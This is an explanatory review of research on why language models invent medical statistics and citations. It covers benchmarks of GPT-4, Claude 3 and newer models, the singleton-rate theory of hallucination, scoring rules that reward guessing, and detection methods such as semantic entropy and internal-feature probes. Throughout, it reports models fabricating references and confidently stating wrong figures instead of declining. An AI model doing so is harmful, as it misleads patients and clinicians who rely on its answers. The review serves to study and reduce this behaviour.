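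According to the journal version, both models answered 13,867 of the questions, of which Claude 3 got 61.2% right and GPT-4 59.5%. GPT-4 answered another 7,348 that Claude 3 had declined, and got 51.5% of them right. Claude 3 therefore tended to decline modestly harder questions. Across groups of disorders, Avnat and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often either model answered and how accurate it was.

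For comparison, two doctors and four medical students took a sample of 100 numeric questions. They were right on 82.3% of the questions they chose to answer, against 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4 on the same sample. When they had to answer every question, they scored 78.2%, against 59.3% for Claude 3 and 53.3% for GPT-4. Picking a range at random would score about 33%, and always picking the most common correct range would score 47%, only six to nine points below GPT-4.

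That baseline also complicates Claude 3's lead. On questions with a low, a middle and a high range, the middle one was most often correct. Claude 3 was right on 81% of the questions it answered where the middle range was correct, but on only 47% where the low range was correct and 37% where the high one was. GPT-4 was right on 48% for the middle range and 64% for each of the others. If the three ranges had been correct equally often, GPT-4 would have scored higher, at about 59% to Claude 3's 55%. Some of Claude 3's correct answers may therefore reflect a preference for the middle option rather than knowledge.

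The gap in accuracy between common and rare diseases was smaller than in Zhu and colleagues' test. GPT-4 was right in 58.7% of its answers about the most widespread disorders and 53.2% of those about the rarest. Claude 3 was more accurate on the rarest disorders (64.4% against 60.5%), but it attempted far fewer of those questions than GPT-4 (929 against 1,637).

Avnat and colleagues also asked 2,542 questions that needed no number, such as which sex is more likely to have osteoarthritis. Both models scored about 68%, which the researchers take as evidence that models handle numbers worse than other medical knowledge. That may be true, but the non-numeric questions could have several correct answers and used a different set of options, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

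The ranges are a more serious limitation. A model that estimated 6% when the true figure was 40% would still pick the right range in the clotting question. In the worked example above, prevalences of 1% and 4.9% would both count as "under 5%", though they lead to very different conclusions about a positive test. Choosing a range is also easier than writing a figure, so these accuracy rates probably overstate how often the same models would write the right number in an ordinary answer.

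The answer key may contain figures that no study reported. The database stores a low and a high estimate for each relation, and Avnat and colleagues used the midpoint, averaging across entries when several produced the same question. This weakness matters less because the ranges are wide. Eleven of the 15 authors worked for Kahun, whose database supplied both the questions and the answers.

### Few tests of newer models

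GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, and tests of newer models on medical figures are scarce. Some recent benchmarks are related but measure something else. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested knowledge of UK public health guidance, and GPT-4.5 scored about 92%. Such guidance is mostly advice rather than figures, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model recalls rates. *EpiQAL* (2026) covers epidemiology, but it gives the model a passage to answer from, much as Zhu and colleagues did in their exploratory test.

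The most relevant recent test is by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. Their example is a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29 who feels tired all the time and asks how likely she is to have diabetes. A good answer requires the rate among people like her, which can differ a lot from the national rate.

Researchers tested models' knowledge of prevalence figures using ten large sources of US data, including national surveys on health, drug use and household finances. They asked for the probability that a person with certain characteristics had a condition or habit, and the answer choices were bands five percentage points wide. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini 63 tasks that combined at least two characteristics, such as diabetes by age and income. The tasks also covered high blood pressure, depression, health insurance,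 drug use and home ownership.

The score compares the model's average error with that of a rule that needs almost no knowledge:

score = 100 × (1 − model's average error / rule's average error)

The score compares a model's error with that of a rule that answers either 50% every time or 0% every time (100% if most people have the trait), whichever is closer to the data. A model that does worse than the rule scores zero. For example, if 12% of adults have a condition, always answering 0% is wrong by 12 points on average, so a model that is wrong by 6 points scores 50.

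GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the openly available models, but Plečko and colleagues still judged their performance poor. A rule that gave everyone the national average, regardless of age, sex or income, scored 46. If the scale had put that rule at zero, every model would have scored close to zero. This comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the rule used the survey's exact average, which they had to recall. But it suggests that the woman with diabetes symptoms would learn about as much from the national rate as from a model's estimate for someone like her.

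These scores average medical and non-medical tasks, so they don't measure accuracy on disease figures alone. The five-point bands are also too wide to test figures for rare diseases, since ALS, at a few cases per 100,000, would fall in the lowest band for every group. Neither this test nor the two earlier ones covered survival rates, which matter to patients with a serious diagnosis.

Plečko and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results. First, they gave two small open models further training on 2,500 short stories about individuals, which another model had written from records in a national drug-use survey. The stories reflected the survey's mix of ages, backgrounds and habits. When they then asked directly for probabilities, the training improved one model's results on six of the ten tasks with a single characteristic, and the other's on three. On all 33 tasks that combined characteristics,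 both models scored zero before and after the training.

Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 web search on 11 tasks where it had scored zero from memory, and it scored zero on all of them again. They had expected an improvement and don't explain the result. Perhaps few web pages give these rates for such specific groups, so someone would have to calculate them from the survey data. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. None concerned a disease, so the result doesn't show whether search would help with a prevalence figure that a government page states outright.

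## 2023 to 2025: the statistical explanation of why models invent rare facts

In Zhu and colleagues' test, all three chatbots were less accurate on rare diseases than on common ones. The obvious reason is that a model learns little about subjects that rarely appear in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) went further in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, arguing that a model that has learned to predict text well will invent facts of a certain kind even if its training text contains no errors, and that how often it will do so can be estimated from that text.

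### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", but it can't work out from a rule what a stranger had for lunch. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic, by contrast, can apply them to sums it has never seen. Many medical facts fall between these extremes. The prevalence of a disease in one country is a fair guide to its prevalence in a bordering country, whereas the page numbers of a case report are arbitrary.

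The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. It is reasonable to expect this of a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, adjusting them would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

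Suppose that 80% of real statements of some kind repeat facts from the training text and 20% report facts that are not in it. A calibrated model will give about 80% of its probability to the facts in the training text. The other 20% has to go to statements that are not in the text, and the model has no basis for separating the true ones from the false ones. Since far more of them are false than true, nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. The model could avoid this by only repeating its training text, but then it would give those facts 100% of its probability instead of 80%, so it would no longer be calibrated.

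### Counting what the training text left out

Nobody can list the facts missing from a body of text, but there is a simple way to estimate their share. It goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, which later work calls the singleton rate:

singleton rate = number of facts that appear exactly once / total number of statements

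If we remove one statement at random from the collection, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. So the singleton rate is the chance that a randomly chosen statement is new relative to all the others, and the next statement will be new with about the same probability.

Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

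hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two corrections are small if the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. The bound also assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it writes about.

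Training on more text does not necessarily make models invent fewer rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a few items are very common and a great many are rare, and that the share appearing only once can stay about the same as the collection grows.

*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up theoretical paper, defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true. A prevalence figure that a model guessed correctly could count as a hallucination, so "hallucination" in this framework is closer to an ungrounded statistic than to a wrong one.

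### From judging to writing

The 2023 argument did not account for questions put to a model or for a model answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

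Their main idea is to compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from real text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It computes the probability that it would write each statement and marks it valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

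err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges on the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements that it would mark valid and how often those statements occur in real text.

A model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate when judging them, minus two corrections that are usually small.

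The proof considers two kinds of mistake. A model marks a false statement valid only if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least 1/|E| to its chance of writing an error. It rejects a true statement when it gives that statement too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability has gone to other statements that it would also reject. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can belong to true statements, so the rest belongs to errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

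When a fact follows no pattern, such as a birthday that the training text never mentions, a model can judge whether a stated answer is correct little better than chance. It misjudges close to 50% of such answers, and close to 100% of the answers it writes itself are wrong. A good model rarely misspells a word, because spelling patterns are easy to learn.

Applied to arbitrary facts, the method gives a bound in terms of the singleton rate again, this time for questions and answers:

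err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Pairs in which the answer is "I don't know" don't count as appearances of a fact. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large training sets.

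The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which would probably make matters worse.
- Each question has one correct answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it.
- Users ask each question about as often as it comes up in the training text.
- The model is calibrated, or close to it. The bound gets weaker as δ grows.

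The assumption about users matters in medicine because people with a rare disease ask about it far more often than writers mention it. Their questions would therefore involve facts missing from the training data more often than the singleton rate suggests.

### An example with a rare disease

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose a model's training text has 1,000 statements of the prevalence of a rare disease, each giving a whole number of cases per million between 1 and 500.

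| Number of diseases | Statements about each | Statements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 700 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

The singleton rate is 20%, because 200 of the 1,000 statements concern a disease that appears only once. (Those 200 diseases are two-thirds of all the diseases covered, but the rate is a share of statements.) So about one in five further statements of this kind would concern a disease that the training text never covered.

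The model's training data doesn't give the prevalence of any of those diseases, and a random guess at one would be right one time in 500. But articles about a disease usually give a figure, because their writers looked it up, so a base model that imitates them will write a number too. If users ask about diseases in the same proportions as they appear in the training data, about 20% of the model's answers will be wrong.

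The 200 diseases that appear once in the training data serve only to estimate how much is missing from it, and the model may well get those 200 right.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the estimate when there are few statements. With 1,000 statements, the correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At the same singleton rate, it would guarantee that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 8% with a million statements and about 18% with 100 million. There may never be that many statements about a subject as narrow as the prevalence of rare diseases.

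Real prevalence figures aren't random, either. A model that has read that Z is an inherited disorder known in only a few families can guess a low number and come close. The theory counts answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't predict how far off a guess will be. It also needs many possible wrong answers. With three ranges to choose from, as in the EBMQA test, 2/|E_c| equals 1 and this bound becomes uninformative, though Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

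### Do citations behave as the theory predicts?

Kalai and Vempala argue that the singleton rate does not explain fabricated references, the best-known kind of hallucination. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears several times online, on its authors' CVs and in publication indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, except for very recent papers, and there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent them because they have limited capacity and have to store a lot besides titles. They recommend letting a model consult a database, even one built only from its own training text.

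If limited capacity is the reason, a model should be more accurate about papers that are mentioned more often in its training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, checked all 100 references by hand, and used each paper's Google Scholar citation count as a rough measure of how often the training data mentioned it. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 were real but had some detail wrong, and 17 were invented.

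Niimi first compared papers above and below the median of 818 citations. On a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct), the more cited papers averaged 1.25 and the less cited ones 0.73. This comparison is partly circular, because an invented paper has no citations and can only fall in the lower group. The averages suggest that nearly all 17 invented papers were in that group.

The results for real papers are better evidence. Niimi used software to score how closely the generated references for 81 of these papers matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). On his fitted line, the score rises by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations, from about 0.53 at 100 to 0.94 at 10,000. The scores don't measure the share of details that are correct, so one reference with invented co-authors, a wrong journal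 and wrong pages still scored 0.80.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. The model begins to reproduce references rather than assemble them when a paper has around 90 citations, and copies them almost word for word above roughly 1,200. The upper threshold is doubtful because it is only the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references in his sample, and all four of the faulty references that he prints in detail have more than 2,600 citations. In one, GPT-4.1 combined the author names from a paper on generative adversarial networks (a method for producing images), which has almost 20,000 citations, with a title that seems to blend the paper's own title with that of a survey of the same field. Niimi calls this memory interference.

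The order in which the details become reliable is more convincing. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose. Co-authors and journals were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. This makes sense, because people mention a paper's title and first author in many places, but its page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. The pattern also fits the early medical counts, in which GPT-3.5 got most volume and page numbers wrong.

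Niimi found no link between a paper's citation count and whether the model got its year right. He suggests that the model guesses a likely year for the topic instead of recalling the paper's own. A simpler explanation could be that he prompted the model for "recent" papers and gave it a template with 2023 filled in as the year. All four of the faulty references he prints are dated 2023.

The prompt also told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but the model still filled in many wrong details. The prompt did not offer the option of listing fewer than five papers. In preliminary runs, Niimi found that longer lists contained more invented references, which supports the suspicion about list length from the 2023 counts, but he gives no figures. The study covers one model and one field, and he collected the citation counts more than a year after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The figures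 of 90 and 1,200 can't be assumed to hold in medicine, where citation habits are different.

For medicine, the closest test is *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025). In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews with at least 20 references each, two on each of three mental disorders. They chose disorders that differ in how well the public and researchers know them. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments such as apps. The table shows how many of the references were fabricated.

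| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Depression had the best results in both columns, as one would expect if exposure matters. But researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, so the bottom right cell, digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, should have had the worst result, but it didn't. GPT-4o gave only 17 references there, fewer than requested, so perhaps it stopped when it ran out instead of filling the list. The result could also be due to chance, because each cell comes from a single answer and the statistical tests treat the references within an answer as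 independent.

The accuracy of the real references followed the same pattern, with 64% free of errors for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives 59% for body dysmorphic disorder, but the table of results adds up to 10 of 34, which is 29%.) Linardon and colleagues also found that 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated references led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

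Both studies support the idea that models invent more on subjects that appear less in their training text, but not that the singleton rate is the cause of invented references. Most of the papers GPT-4.1 got wrong had probably appeared in its training text many times, so it failed to retain details it was trained on. The comparison of writing with judging can explain this, since a model that has stored a reference poorly will also judge it poorly. But almost any error would fit that explanation, so it is hard to refute.

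### Why a model need not invent anything

Invention isn't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models". They describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It would never hallucinate, because it would answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

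Such a program would not be calibrated in the sense the bound requires, because it is not designed to match the frequencies of real text. The claim in the 2023 paper's title holds only for models that are calibrated in this sense. The term is confusing here because, in everyday use, a well-calibrated adviser knows when to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call that behavioural calibration, and a model can have it without being calibrated in the statistical sense.

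Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't be enough to get the same result. A likely reason is that writers say they don't know when they themselves lack a fact, so a model that imitates them learns which questions people can't answer rather than which ones it can't answer itself.

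The bound is also limited to base models, which patients rarely use. Before releasing a chatbot, developers post-train the base model on examples of good answers and reward the answers that people or other programs prefer. This changes the model's probabilities a lot. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. The singleton rate therefore can't definitely predict how often a finished chatbot will invent facts. It explains why base models tend to invent them, but not why post-training doesn't remove that tendency.

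### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare their models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

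The 2026 version gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it ranked lower under the usual scoring. GPT-4 and Claude 3 showed the same pattern in the EBMQA test.

Their remedy is to take away points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose that a model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score from answering is

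p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t, so the penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence p is above the chosen level t.

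| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A chatbot that is 60% sure of a prevalence figure should give it when the penalty is 1 and keep quiet when it is 3. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

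Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every use. An invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym, and an invented drug dose presumably does too. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer at least shows the model how serious an error would be.

### Does the remedy work?

For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties for errors on four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for declining to answer, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a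 quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. With ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalties stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty level, including zero. At zero, however, they had changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

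This experiment shows that scoring can change which method looks better. It doesn't show that scoring is why current models guess, because the researchers changed the instructions and the marking without retraining any model. They argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by benchmark scores, so models end up doing whatever the benchmarks reward. That is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the effect is.

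Pressure from public leaderboards may not fully explain why models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines to answer more often than o4-mini and is slightly less accurate, so lower accuracy evidently doesn't rule out a release. A developer can also penalise wrong answers in its own training even if public leaderboards don't. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so their focus on other people's benchmarks looks slightly convenient, though their examples include OpenAI's own models. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still hallucinates and said that GPT-5 does so significantly less.

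In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argued that post-training makes hallucination worse by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error. The 2025 paper is more cautious. It cites evidence that training on human preferences reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and claims only that the benchmarks make further progress difficult. Both can be right if post-training corrects errors that many people would recognise but does little about obscure ones. A person rating answers can easily spot a popular myth but is unlikely to check a page number or the prevalence of a rare disease.

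Teaching a model the missing facts directly can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which looked at fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. When the examples contained facts that were new to the model, hallucinations became less common at first, then more common. One possible reason is that the model learns from such examples to state things its earlier training doesn't support, and then does the same with questions the new examples didn't cover. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on newly described diseases would therefore need to test it on other diseases too.

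## 2023 to 2026: whether a model can tell that it is inventing, and why it sounds certain

Penalties for wrong answers can only help if something in the model separates a guess from a remembered fact. Some researchers have looked for such a sign by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. Others have examined the numbers the model computes while it writes.

### Asking who wrote the paper

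Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model can identify its own invented references without looking anything up. They asked six models for the titles of five existing references on each of 200 randomly chosen computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as hallucinated if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

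GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, GPT-3.5 invented 59.6%, and the older GPT-3 invented 73.6%. Three sizes of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, invented between 66% and 77% of theirs.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. First, they asked directly whether the paper existed, repeating the question ten times, and calculated the share of yes answers. Second, they asked indirectly by having the model name the paper's authors three times, in separate sessions so that one answer couldn't influence the next. The same model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the average was the title's score. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions.

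For example, one answer attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three others, while another attributed it to Ran Gelles and two others, with no names in common. We would expect this if the title is invented. A real paper's authors appear beside its title in many documents, so the model assigns most of the probability to one list, but an invented title has no such list, so each run can produce different plausible names.

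Agrawal and colleagues summarised the results using AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.878 for the author question and 0.887 for the simplest direct question. For GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2, the author question did better than the direct ones, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model. None of these methods was effective for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

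The author question fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, each of the three times it was asked who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In medicine, a model asked who wrote the *Neurology* article that Bard invented might well name Mehta every time, because the registry report by Mehta and colleagues begins with almost the same words. The method can also reject a real paper if the model never learned who wrote it.

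Agrawal and colleagues say that anyone who only wants to know whether a paper exists should search a catalogue. Their result matters more for what it suggests about why models invent titles. If a model can often tell its real titles from its invented ones, it had useful information when it wrote them that the writing process didn't use. However, the study covered only 2023 models and computer science titles, and the researchers didn't check whether consistent answers about a paper's authors were correct.

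### Semantic entropy, step by step

Comparing answers is harder when each one is a sentence, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings instead of wordings. The method has three steps:

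1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share.

Here is a made-up example. Someone asks ten times for the prevalence of ALS among Black Americans, and counts answers instead of using the model's probabilities. (The Oxford team used such a count for GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI did not release at the time, and found that it worked about as well.)

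| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 per 100,000 | "2.8 per 100,000" three times, "about 2.8 in every 100,000 people" twice, "28 per million" once | 0.6 |
| 5.5 per 100,000 | "5.5 per 100,000" twice, "5.5 in every 100,000 people" once | 0.3 |
| 9.1 per 100,000 | "9.1 per 100,000" once | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if no two did. Counting each wording as a different answer would give 1.70, which would overstate the disagreement.

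The team tested six open models on five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. One life-science question asked what the protein STARD10 does. It carries fats within cells, but the largest Llama 2 said that it inhibits a pathway that controls cell growth. When asked again, the model linked it to the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA when egg and sperm cells form, and the breakdown of fats. Semantic entropy flagged these answers because they differed in meaning.

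For longer text, the researchers split GPT-4's short biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then measured how much the answers to those questions varied. This also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. Medical answers usually contain several claims, so checking them would probably have to work the same way, which would take a lot of computation.

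The method misses any error that the model makes consistently, including false claims repeated in the training text and outdated guidance. If all ten answers in the ALS example had been 5.5, the rate for the whole population, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong. The method can also raise false alarms. In one case it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, although both were correct. Medical figures can cause the same problem, because "2.8" and "about 3" don't strictly imply each other.

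*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety check in hospitals, because it needs no retraining and works with different models. But it would let some wrong answers through. At an AUC of 0.79, a wrong answer scores as more certain than a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. If the model repeats an error consistently and the check misses it, asking the same model again won't catch it either.

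### Names the model recognises

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows that its answers vary, but not what happens inside the model as it writes one. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined this internal process. At each token, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such a list into a small number of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

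Researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features inside the model that were active almost only for known entities or almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features worked across all four types of entity and appeared in the model's middle layers, before it had started writing the answer.

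To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers changed them. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's influence throughout the model made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

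Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some components of the model move facts about a name to the place where the answer begins, and they draw heavily on the name when it is known. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw on the name less, even when it was well known.

The researchers had found the features in the base model, which had no training as an assistant, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. A base model may therefore invent facts about a name even when a feature marks that name as unknown.

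### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces answers, and introduced it to general readers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found a "default" circuit that makes Claude decline to answer. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress that circuit, and it answers.

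This works well for names the model has learned a lot about and for names absent from its training data. It fails when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model hasn't learned the fact in question. In the study's example, which the review *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also discusses, Claude was asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and gave the title of a well-known paper that other people had written. Because the paper exists but the author is wrong, this is the same kind of inaccurate reference as those in the medical counts.

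A model can also recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that tests similar features in several languages, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. The steering still worked on this false answer.

For medical questions, the most common case may be the in-between one, where the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. Nearly every model will recognise "ALS", but its prevalence among Black Americans in a given year is a much rarer fact. Asking for references makes things worse, because the question names the disease but not the paper the model needs. There is no title for the model to recognise until it has written one. No one has traced this mechanism in a medical answer, so its role here is a guess. It would fit the results of Zhu and colleagues, though, since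 Bard and ChatGPT-4 usually gave a figure even for rare diseases.

### A search inside medical models

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for a sign of error when models answer medical questions. They tested three small models with extra medical training (BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA) and a general one, Llama 3.1. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from two sets of medical exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA) and two sets of questions about research abstracts (both from PubMedQA). The researchers labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated, so "hallucinated" here includes ordinary mistakes.

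They then trained a probe, a simple statistical formula that uses the activity of the model's neurons around the start of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer will be wrong. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, and they concluded that medical hallucination is readily detectable from a model's internal activity.

That conclusion is too strong for two of the four models, because the question sets differ so much in difficulty. Meditron got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in the larger PubMedQA set. A probe that only identified which set a question came from would therefore seem to detect errors. The table below compares how well such a probe would do, calculated from the paper's counts, with the real probe's result.

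| Model | Probe, all questions together | Knowing only the question set | Probe, MedMCQA alone | Probe, MedQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

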